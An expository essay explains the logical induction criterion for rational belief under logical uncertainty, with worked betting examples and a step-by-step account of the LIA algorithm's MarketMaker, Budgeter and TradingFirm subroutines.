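# The Logical Induction Criterion: One Standard of Rational Belief, Many Procedures That Meet It

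## Why limited reasoners need a standard other than consistency

The logical induction criterion is a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims when there is too little time or computing power to settle them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which others may bet. Roughly, the reasoner meets the criterion if no betting strategy that a fast enough program could produce wins unlimited money from it at limited risk. Philosophers and statisticians had been trying to solve the underlying problem, called logical uncertainty, since at least 1950.

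### A program nobody has had time to run

Suppose a computer has one input wire and one output wire, and an observer knows exactly which program it runs. She may still be unsure what the output will be, either because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even and she has never worked that out.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this case to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Her uncertainty about the coin is *empirical*, because she can't find out how it fell by thinking alone. Once she looks, Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising her beliefs. Her uncertainty about the digit is *logical*, because she already has all the information that determines the digit and lacks only the time to compute it.

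Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty. Many believe the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, though nobody has proved it. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture because of this result, but they knew of no principled way to decide how much.

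Logicians make such claims exact by fixing a list of axioms. Peano arithmetic is the standard list for the whole numbers, with basic rules for addition and multiplication and the principle of mathematical induction. A sentence is *provable* if a finite chain of steps, each following a fixed rule, leads to it from the axioms. It is *refutable* if such a chain leads to its negation, and *independent* if it is neither provable nor refutable. A claim about a particular digit of π is always provable or refutable, since the finished calculation amounts to a proof. But Kurt Gödel and J. B. Rosser showed in the 1930s that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, has independent sentences, which no calculation from the axioms can settle.

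### Why every theorem gets probability 1

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms of probability: every probability lies between 0 and 1, every tautology has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims holds is the sum of their probabilities.

Now suppose A implies B. Then B can hold in two incompatible ways, with A or without it, so

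pr(B) = pr(A) + pr(B and not A),

and pr(B) cannot be smaller than pr(A). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, and so it also follows from those axioms together with "1 + 1 = 2". The observer must therefore be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and leaves φ with 0. The natural estimate of one in ten is ruled out either way, and the axioms contain no allowance for the time it takes to find out which way it is.

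Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. Reading "tautology" narrowly weakens the requirement but doesn't remove it. According to the encyclopedia's entry, some authors demand probability 1 only for the truths of propositional logic (those that hold by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone), while others demand it for every logical truth. On the narrow reading, φ may have probability one tenth, because its truth depends on arithmetic. But the observer must still recognise every tautology immediately, however long it is. The obvious way to check whether a formula with 100 basic clauses is a tautology is to write out a table with 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

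On the wide reading, which extends the demand to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, no computer can meet it, however fast. A program that gave every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0 would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for Peano arithmetic, assuming the axioms are consistent.

### The Dutch book argument

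The standard argument for obeying the axioms of probability comes from Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937), who treated a degree of belief as a price. Someone who believes S to degree 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who believes both S and not-S to degree 0.51. A bookie sells her a ticket on each, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets back $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. A reasoner is open to one exactly when her prices break the axioms. De Finetti called prices that obey the axioms *coherent*.

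In the digit example, the observer will buy or sell a ticket on φ for 10 cents. A bookie who has let the program run overnight knows whether φ is true. If it is, he buys a ticket from her, and she loses 90 cents because she owes him $1. If φ is false, he sells her a ticket, and she loses the 10 cents she paid for it.

Under De Finetti's test, knowing the digit differs from ordinary inside information, such as having peeked at a coin. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every logically possible case. A bookie who has peeked at the coin has no Dutch book, because the coin could have fallen the other way, whereas no logically possible case has a different digit. Eells pointed out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bookie needs to know no more than his victim about matters of fact, because logical and mathematical skill is enough. Lacking a single logical fact therefore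 exposes her to a sure loss, and only logical omniscience would protect her completely.

### Three attempts to ask for less

The statistician I. J. Good (1950) illustrated the difficulty in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* with the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. He wrote that it is natural, at least for betting purposes, to put the probability at about one tenth, but "unfortunately" his own theory forced him to reject that judgment. He thought the matter had practical importance too, since chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a theorem that seems very likely. For example, someone may take a term of a convergent sequence to be close to the limit because the last few terms lie close together.

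Good's remedy was to change the axiom that equivalent propositions must have equal probabilities, so that it applies only if you have seen that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 once you have proved it, and a set of beliefs that turns out to contain a contradiction is "now unreasonable" rather than unreasonable all along. Good only sketched this change, though he thought the rest of the theory would go through much as before. But the new axiom doesn't constrain how you treat equivalent propositions before you see that they are equivalent. Someone who puts the probability of a 7 at 0.97, for no reason, and spreads the remaining 0.03 over the other nine digits, breaks none of Good's rules until she does the calculation.

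In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking went further in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility in the axioms with what he called personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for you if you do not know it to be false. In his sense of knowledge, you can know p, know that p implies q, and know that the inference from these to q is valid, and still not know q because you have never put them together. Hacking also changed the Dutch book argument so that the bookie may know no more than the agent does, including about logic.

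Eells objected that Hacking's rule is too lenient because, on his reading, it requires only that you not *know* your beliefs are incoherent. If you haven't noticed the incoherence, no admissible bookie has either, so you count as rational. The objection seems right, at least against a standard meant to distinguish good reasoning from bad, because the less a person works out, the easier the standard is to meet.

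Eells had come to the subject from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet it counted in favour of his theory. On the orthodox account it could not, because evidence that already has probability 1 cannot change the probability of any theory. Daniel Garber had suggested in 1983 that scientists learned a logical fact, that the theory *implied* the old evidence. They could learn this only if they were not logically omniscient. So Garber treated each claim that one sentence implies another as a basic clause with no internal structure. A reasoner could give such a claim any probability, except that someone certain of A and certain that A implies B must be certain of B. Garber still required omniscience about propositional logic.

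Eells thought Garber had drawn the line in the wrong place. Under Garber's view, a reasoner would have to be certain of enormously complicated tautologies but could doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", which is obvious but falls outside propositional logic. Eells argued that the line should depend on how complex a logical fact is, or else that rationality should come in degrees according to where the line falls for a given person. He did not offer a measure of complexity, and said that developing one was beyond the scope of his paper.

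Computer science has a rough measure of difficulty that could serve here. A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. For n = 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly, while 2<sup>n</sup> steps would take it longer than the sun will last. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shortened account of their theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit Hacking and Eells with the call for a weaker Dutch book rule and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the case for bringing in computational complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookie to strategies that a polynomial-time program can construct, rather than sorting logical facts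 into those a reasoner must see and those she may miss. This bookie may well know things the reasoner does not, which Hacking's could not, but he does not automatically know every theorem.

### Criteria and procedures

Coherence is a *criterion*, a property that a set of beliefs has or lacks, rather than a *procedure* for arriving at beliefs. Many different procedures produce coherent beliefs.

A coin of unknown bias has come up heads eight times in ten tosses. Anna started out thinking every bias equally likely, so by Bayes' theorem her probability for heads on the next toss is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. Ben started out quite confident that the coin was fair, as if he had begun like Anna and then seen 49 heads and 49 tails. His probability is (8 + 50)/(10 + 100), or about 0.53. Carl was certain from the start that the coin was fair, and his probability is still 0.5. All three are coherent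 by de Finetti's criterion, because no bookie can make a Dutch book against any of them. Given enough tosses, Anna and Ben will come to agree, but Carl will stay at 0.5 forever and remain coherent, even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. Good accepted this kind of freedom in his own theory, which "abandons the attempt to obtain unique results".

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, seems at first to remove the freedom. It predicts the next bit in a string of zeros and ones by considering every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far. A program of length k gets the weight 2<sup>−k</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. The prediction comes from the total weight of the programs that output each possible next bit. No computer can carry this out exactly, but the ideal method is guaranteed to predict as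 well as any computable method, to within a constant amount of error.

The length of a program, however, depends on the machine that runs it. A universal machine can imitate any other, given a suitable translator, and there are infinitely many universal machines. If it takes a 100-bit translator to run one machine's programs on another, the weights that the two assign to the same string can differ by a factor of up to about 2<sup>100</sup>. That factor stays fixed as the data grow, so the two machines' predictions converge in the long run on any sequence that a computable process generates, though they can be far apart early on. "Solomonoff induction" therefore names a family of methods, one for each universal machine. The resulting weighting is called a *universal semimeasure*, and Garrabrant and colleagues state a theorem that holds for every such semimeasure. For any finite string, the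 probability that a logical inductor (their name for any reasoner that meets the criterion) approaches in the long run is at least some positive constant times the weight that the semimeasure gives. Changing the machine changes only the constant.

The logical induction criterion is like coherence in this respect. The abstract of the 2016 paper can give another impression because it announces a computable algorithm before describing it as one instance of a logical inductor. The 2017 version opens with the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, that a computer can run it and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They derive ten more from the criterion, so those ten hold for every logical inductor. But another logical inductor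 may give φ a different probability on a particular day than their algorithm does.

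## The logical induction criterion, defined

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Most of these terms have technical meanings.

### Markets

The definition starts with a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A *pricing* is a computable function that gives each sentence of the language a rational number (a fraction) between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub>, ..., one for each day. If P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 0.75, a share of φ costs 75 cents on day n, and the reasoner behind the market must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, like the tickets in de Finetti's argument, so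 the price serves as her probability for φ.

A pricing doesn't have to be coherent or even sensible. A market can price every sentence, including "1+1=2", at 50 cents every day, but that market doesn't meet the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column a day. She has to write her beliefs down because otherwise it is unclear which ones she already holds and which she could reach with more work. For example, most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count if the sum is a long row of ones.

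### Deductive processes and plausible worlds

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D<sub>1</sub> ⊆ D<sub>2</sub> ⊆ D<sub>3</sub> ⊆ …. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. One could also picture mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database, but the definition does not require the sentences to have proofs.

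A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if it respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. PC(D<sub>n</sub>) is the set of worlds that are plausible on day n, meaning the propositionally consistent worlds in which everything in D<sub>n</sub> is true. As the list grows, this set can shrink but never grow.

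This test ignores all logic beyond the connectives. It treats an equation such as "1+1=2", or a sentence that begins with "there exists", as a single unit with no internal structure. So early on, "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds, and in others the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8. Even "for all x, if x is F then x is F", the obvious truth in Eells's objection to Garber, is false in some plausible worlds until the deductive process rules those worlds out. A deductive process for Peano arithmetic therefore has to list the axioms of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") along with the theorems about numbers.

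This test is crude, but a computer can carry it out. Given D<sub>n</sub> and an assignment of true and false to finitely many sentences, a finite truth table shows whether the assignment is still possible. No program can decide whether such an assignment is consistent with the whole of Peano arithmetic. If the list eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with some theory, Garrabrant and colleagues speak of a logical inductor over that theory.

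### Trading strategies and traders

Suppose "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach buys four shares of "1+1=2" and sells three of "1+1≠2" and one of the conjecture. A seller receives the share's price now and owes $1 if the sentence is true. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so its cash falls by $2.47.

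The value of the whole order depends on the world. If 1+1=2 and the conjecture is true, the four shares pay $4 and the trader owes $1, leaving it 53 cents ahead. If 1+1=2 and the conjecture is false, the trader is $1.53 ahead. If "1+1=2" is false and the conjecture is true, the trader owes $4 and has lost $6.47. That loss counts for as long as such a world remains plausible.

In symbols, an order on day n is a sum

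T<sub>n</sub> = ξ<sub>1</sub>·(φ<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub>)) + … + ξ<sub>k</sub>·(φ<sub>k</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>k</sub>)),

where ξ<sub>1</sub> is the number of shares of φ<sub>1</sub> that the trader buys, and a negative number means a sale. To find the gain or loss in a world W, put 1 for each sentence that is true in W and 0 for each that is false. If you put in the market's own prices instead, every bracket is zero. Each order is therefore a fair bet by the reasoner's own probabilities.

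The quantities ξ may be formulas rather than fixed numbers, and these formulas may contain the price of any sentence on any day up to and including day n. Garrabrant and colleagues allow the formulas to use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and division by the larger of 1 and another value, which prevents division by zero. A *trading strategy* for day n is an order whose quantities are formulas of this kind.

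For example, let δ be the price of "not not φ" minus the price of φ, and suppose a trader's strategy is to buy δ shares of φ and sell δ shares of "not not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, then δ is 0.1, so the trader pays 4 cents and receives 5. The shares cancel in every plausible world, because φ and "not not φ" always have the same truth value, so the trader keeps the extra cent. If "not not φ" is cheaper than φ, δ is negative and the same formula reverses the trade. The profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ is about.

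A *trader* is an infinite sequence of trading strategies T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>, …, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if some program, given n, writes out T<sub>n</sub> in time polynomial in n. This limit covers writing the strategy but not carrying it out. The program writes a formula with blanks for the prices, and the blanks are filled in when the market sets its prices, which may take far longer to compute.

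### Exploitation

After n days, a trader's net worth in a world W is the sum of its gains and losses there on all its orders so far. Garrabrant and colleagues collect these figures for every day and for every world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W in PC(D<sub>n</sub>) }.

The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount in any world still plausible at the time, while its possible gains in such worlds have no limit.

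Suppose a share of "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the first day on which the sentence appears in the deductive process, and suppose nothing in the process settles it earlier. After n days the trader has n shares and has spent n/2 dollars. Before day t, it is n/2 dollars ahead in the plausible worlds where 1+1=2 and n/2 dollars behind in the others. From day t on, 1+1=2 in every plausible world, so the trader is n/2 dollars ahead in all of them. If t is 10, the trader's largest loss in any plausible world is $4.50, on day 9. It is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Because its losses are bounded and its gains are not, the trader exploits the market.

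The trader has to keep buying after the proof appears. If it stopped on day t, its winnings would stop at t/2 dollars, and it would not have exploited the market.

A trader can still exploit a market whose price tends to $1 if the price approaches $1 too slowly. Suppose that after day t the price is 1 − 1/n dollars on day n, so the trader gains 1/n dollars that day. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows very slowly (it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10), but it grows without bound, and so do the trader's winnings. If the price were only 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars short of $1, this trader's gains would be bounded, but a trader that doubled its order every day could still make unbounded gains. Once a sentence is on the list, its price must therefore eventually approach $1 very fast, though the criterion sets no date by which this must start.

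A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove individually, although it proves "φ or ψ". The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $20 | +$15 |
| only φ true | $10 | +$5 |
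| only ψ true | $10 | +$5 |
| neither true | $0 | −$5 |

When "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, the worlds in the bottom row stop being plausible. From then on the trader is at least $5 ahead, although no proof will ever show which of the two sentences is true. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. The two prices are inconsistent with each other, since at least one of the sentences must be true and a share in each costs only 50 cents together. De Finetti's bookie would have made the same bet, but he could have counted his profit at once, whereas the trader's profit counts only when the deductive process has listed the disjunction.

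To exploit the market, a trader must have a limit on its possible losses and no limit on its possible gains. Suppose the price of some undecided sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It profits on every round, but while it holds the shares, they are worthless in some plausible worlds. It could lose about $4 in the first round, $40 in the second and $400 in the third. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market. A more careful trader that never holds more than one share at a time does exploit the market, because it makes 20 cents on each swing and never risks more than 40 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader like this to prove that a logical inductor's prices can't swing this way forever.

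To have a floor, the trader must avoid large losses in every plausible world, but it has no ceiling if it gets further and further ahead in at least one plausible world, which may be a different one each day. The criterion therefore forbids prices that let someone risk a dollar in total for an unlimited possible gain, even if that gain and the reasoner's matching loss never happen.

### What the criterion covers and what it leaves open

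In other words, the criterion requires that if an efficiently computable trader's set of net worths is bounded below, it is also bounded above.

The criterion applies to every such trader, whether or not anyone could know in advance which one will win. Take the claim from the previous section that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. One trader buys a share of it every day and another sells one every day. Both strategies are easy to compute, and one of them is right. If the price stayed at 10 cents forever, the trader who was right would exploit the market once the digit had been computed and listed. So the price can stay at 10 cents until the deductive process lists the digit, but not forever. Similarly, for any finite set of facts, there is a trader whose program already contains them. But a program can't store an endless list of facts, so to bet correctly on a new digit every day, it has to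 work out each answer within its time limit.

The criterion also refers to one particular deductive process. Suppose one process lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic together with an independent sentence φ, and another lists the same axioms with "not φ". Relative to the first, a logical inductor's price for φ must go to $1, and relative to the second it must go to zero, so no market satisfies the criterion relative to both. (A stronger version, for methods that work whatever the deductive process, comes up in a later section.)

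Finally, the criterion covers infinitely many days, so no finite record of prices can show that a market passes or fails. If "1+1=2" costs 50 cents for the first million days, a trader that buys one share a day may win $500,000, and the market can still be a logical inductor if it corrects the price afterward. A trader that buys ten shares a day wins $5 million. For a market to pass, each trader with bounded risk must have some ceiling on its winnings, but no single ceiling can cover all such traders, because any trader can be copied with larger orders.

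The definition contains no deadline, and for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, no program could compute one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by supposing that some program could compute, for any theorem and any margin of error, a day by which a given logical inductor's price will be within that margin of $1 for good. You could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof of φ while checking whether its price misses one of the deadlines. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles below $1, as it does for every logical inductor, and eventually misses a deadline. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory, so the supposed program can't exist.

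Nor, since it is a criterion and not a procedure, does the definition contain anything about how the reasoner arrives at her prices.

### Why orders must change continuously with prices

A trading strategy may use only continuous operations, so a small enough change in the prices changes its order only slightly. This excludes a rule such as "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one", because the order jumps at 50 cents.

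The reason is that sentences can be about the market itself. Since a program computes the prices, arithmetic can describe that program, and a technique of Gödel's gives a liar sentence χ that amounts to "my price on day n is below 50 cents". Suppose the jumping rule were allowed and applied to χ on day n. At a price of 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader buys a share worth $1 for 49 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader trades at every price and always gains at least 50 cents.

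Each day has its own liar sentence. A trader could bet on one, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then bet on another, so that it never had more than $1 at risk. It would exploit every market over Peano arithmetic, whatever prices the reasoner set, so if such traders were allowed, there would be no logical inductors over arithmetic.

Suppose the trader instead changes its order gradually as the price rises. It buys one share at 49 cents or less, half a share at 49.5 cents, and none at 50 cents, then sells half a share at 50.5 cents and one share at 51 cents or more. If the price is exactly 50 cents, χ is false, but the trader holds no shares and gains nothing. A price at which the trader neither buys nor sells always exists, because a quantity that changes continuously from positive to negative has to pass through zero. With many sentences and many traders, the argument needs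 a fixed-point theorem, which is central to the existence proof in the next section.

This rule limits traders very little. The slope in the example is two cents wide, but if it were a billionth of a cent wide, the trader would behave like the jumping one except at prices extremely close to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that traders see prices only to a finite precision. That seems a natural restriction for any real bettor, but the main reason for the rule is that the criterion would be impossible to meet without it.

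### Why polynomial time

A trader could get around the continuity rule if it could compute the market's price for χ in advance. Suppose it calculates that χ will cost 49.97 cents on day n, then orders exactly one share. This order is continuous because its size doesn't depend on prices, and the trader gains just over 50 cents. Only the limit on its computing time prevents this. So no polynomial-time program can compute the prices of a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. The reasoner must have more computing time than any of the traders she has to withstand.

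The criterion has to limit which traders it considers. If it included every computable trader, then for any computable market, some trader would run the market's own program, find the price of each day's liar sentence and bet accordingly, so no computable market would meet the criterion.

The polynomial-time limit is a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their framework is not tied to polynomial time, and in the shortened account they call it "not crucial to the definition". They chose it for convenience. If an efficient program runs another efficient program once for each day so far, the total time is still polynomial, so they can build complicated traders out of simple ones without checking the exact running time at every step. A limit of n<sup>2</sup> steps doesn't have this property, because n runs of an n<sup>2</sup>-step program take n<sup>3</sup> steps.

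A stricter limit on traders' computing time leaves fewer traders to guard against, so more markets meet the criterion. Some of these markets take less time to compute, but Garrabrant and colleagues call them "dumber" inductors. If traders had only n<sup>2</sup> steps, a pattern that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps to recognise could stay mispriced forever. Under a looser limit, such as 2<sup>n</sup> steps, every market that meets the criterion also meets the polynomial version. Its prices must reflect patterns that no polynomial-time program can find, but they take even longer to compute.

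## One algorithm that meets the criterion, and how to obtain others

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some market meets the criterion. They do this with an algorithm that computes such a market, called LIA (for "logical induction algorithm"). LIA merges all the efficiently computable traders into one large trader and sets prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. You can find such prices for any single trader if you know in advance how it will respond to every possible price.

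The algorithm has three subroutines. MarketMaker sets the prices, TradingFirm combines the traders into one, and Budgeter limits each trader's losses so that they don't cancel out another trader's winnings in the combination.

### MarketMaker: prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

On day n, MarketMaker receives a trading strategy and the prices from all earlier days. The strategy is a formula that takes day n's prices as inputs, so MarketMaker can compute what the trader would buy or sell at any prices before posting them.

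To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting trial prices:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices)).

If the trader would buy φ, the rule raises its price, and if the trader would sell, the rule lowers it, keeping the price between 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but it moves the price in the right direction. The prices of the k sentences in an order form a point in a k-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The rule is continuous because orders change continuously with prices, so it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

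At those prices, the trader buys φ only if φ costs $1, since otherwise the rule would raise the price. A share bought for $1 never makes a profit. Similarly, the trader sells φ only if φ costs $0, and a share sold for $0 never makes a profit. So the trader makes no profit in any world.

Suppose a trader orders 0.6 − p shares of φ when the price is p dollars, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The rule turns every price p into p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6, so the fixed point is 60 cents, where the trader orders nothing.

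The rule may have several fixed points. A trader that follows trends might order p − 0.5 shares, buying when φ costs more than 50 cents and selling when it costs less. The rule then leaves three prices unchanged: 0, 50 cents and $1. At $1, the trader spends 50 cents on half a share, which will pay back at most 50 cents. All three prices are safe for the reasoner, though they represent very different degrees of belief in φ.

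Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find a fixed point, and the prices there may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore checks finite lists of rational prices one by one and takes the first at which the trader would gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. Each check takes finitely many steps because only the truth values of the sentences in the trader's order matter. The search always ends because some rational prices are close enough to the fixed point to keep the trader's gain within that limit.

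Suppose MarketMaker tries the prices 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on against the trader that orders 0.6 − p shares every day.

| Day | Largest gain allowed | Price chosen | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | $1 | 0 | +40¢ |
| 2 | 25¢ | 50¢ | +5¢ | −5¢ |
| 3 | 12.5¢ | 50¢ | +5¢ | −5¢ |
| 4 | 6.25¢ | 50¢ | +5¢ | −5¢ |
| 5 and after | 3.125¢ and falling | 60¢ | 0 | 0 |

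The trader ends up 15 cents ahead if φ is true and 25 cents ahead if it is false. In any world, any trader's gains add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so no trader exploits the market.

This holds in every world, including worlds that the deductive process has ruled out. MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process. It also assigns a price of zero to every sentence that isn't in the day's order, so each of LIA's price lists has only finitely many entries above zero.

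### Budgeter: a limit on losses

MarketMaker protects the reasoner against only one trader, so the traders have to be merged into one. Adding up their orders is not enough. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, the two together gain nothing, and MarketMaker would accept prices that the first trader is exploiting. Each trader's losses therefore have to be limited, so that they can't offset another trader's unlimited winnings.

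Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. Each day, for every plausible world, it compares what the trader could lose on that day's order with what the trader has left, which is b plus the trader's net worth in that world. If the order could lose more than the trader has left in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales the whole order down until it can't. If the trader's original orders would already have lost b dollars or more in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all later orders, even if the deductive process has since ruled that world out.

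Suppose the reckless trader from the previous section, which buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 in rounds of 10, 100, 1,000 and more shares, has a budget of $5. The first round risks only $4, so Budgeter doesn't change it, and the trader makes $2. The trader can now lose $7 before it is $5 below where it started. The next order risks $40, so Budgeter scales it down to 7/40 of its size, or 17.5 shares. Because the original order would have exceeded the budget, Budgeter also cancels all later orders, including the sale. The trader keeps its 17.5 shares, and if the sentence turns out to be false, it ends up exactly $5 down.

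The careful trader never holds more than one share, so it stays within its budget and trades as before. Any trader that exploits a market also does this if its budget is large enough, because exploitation by definition requires a limit on losses.

LIA uses the deductive process only in Budgeter. It has no instruction to raise the price of a proved sentence. But once φ appears in the deductive process, Budgeter excludes the worlds in which φ is false. Traders that keep selling φ below $1 then use up their budgets, while traders that buy it don't.

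### TradingFirm: all the traders at once

TradingFirm needs a list of the efficiently computable traders. Garrabrant and colleagues list every pair of a program and a polynomial, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it runs in polynomial time. On day n, TradingFirm runs each program it is using for at most the number of steps that the paired polynomial gives for n. If the program has written a valid trading strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader makes no trades that day. The step limit ensures that every trader on the list is efficiently computable, and the list includes all such traders because each one's program is paired with a large enough polynomial.

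The kth trader starts on day k, so TradingFirm handles only n traders on day n. Missing the first k − 1 days changes a trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so a trader that would have exploited the market still does.

No program can compute in advance how large a budget a trader will need. TradingFirm therefore makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. There are infinitely many copies, but on any given day, budgets above some computable size are too large to limit a trader's orders. The copies of a trader with those budgets all place the same order, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step.

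The most that all the copies together can lose is the sum of b·2<sup>−k−b</sup> over all k and b, which is $2.

On day n, LIA first runs TradingFirm, which uses the prices from earlier days to write one combined strategy. It then runs MarketMaker, which finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. LIA uses those prices for the day.

To see why this protects against each trader separately, take the copy of trader k with budget b. The combined trader's total gain is always less than $1, and the other copies can have lost at most $2 between them. So the copy's gain, after scaling, is less than $3. Before scaling, it is less than

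3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars.

If an efficiently computable trader exploited LIA, one of its copies would have a budget large enough that the copy was never scaled down or stopped, and its gains would grow without limit. Because every copy's gains are in fact limited, no such trader exploits LIA.

The limit on a trader's winnings can be very large. With a budget of $5, the tenth trader can win up to $98,304. With a budget of $1, the thousandth trader's limit has 302 digits, but the criterion allows any finite limit.

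### Two traders and one sentence

In a small version of LIA, a bull orders 0.8 − p shares of φ each day and a bear orders 0.2 − p. Each has a single budget of $1, and both start on day 1. The bull comes first on the list, so its weight is 1/4 and the bear's is 1/8. Leaving aside MarketMaker's tolerance, their combined order is

¼(0.8 − p) + ⅛(0.2 − p) = 0.225 − 0.375p,

which is zero when φ costs 60 cents. At that price, after scaling, the bull buys a twentieth of a share and the bear sells a twentieth. In effect they are betting against each other, and the reasoner has no stake in the result. If the bear came first on the list, the price would be 40 cents.

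Now suppose φ appears in the deductive process on day 4. The bear has been losing 16 cents a day, before scaling, in the worlds where φ is true, and those are now the only plausible worlds. After six days the bear has 4 cents left. On day 7 Budgeter scales down the bear's order, and the price rises to about 73 cents. From day 8 the bear is out of the market, so the bull is the only trader and the price stays at 80 cents.

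That is too low for a proven sentence. A trader that buys one share a day would exploit this market, so the bull and the bear alone don't produce a logical inductor. Suppose the list has a third trader, with a budget of $1 and a weight of 1/16, that buys one share every day from day 4. Once the bear is out, the two remaining traders are net buyers at any price below $1, so on day 8 the price goes to $1. LIA's list contains every efficiently computable trader, so it includes one like this for every sentence that the deductive process ever lists.

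### The arbitrary choices in LIA

The proof uses very few details of this construction, so most of the choices could have been different, as long as a program can still carry them out.

| Choice | In LIA | What the proof needs | Another choice that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of traders | Program and polynomial pairs in some fixed order | Every efficiently computable trader appears | Swap any two traders |
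| Budgets | $1, $2, $3, … | No largest budget | $2, $4, $6, … |
| Weights | 2<sup>−k−b</sup> | All weights are positive, and the copies' total possible loss is finite | 3<sup>−k−b</sup> |
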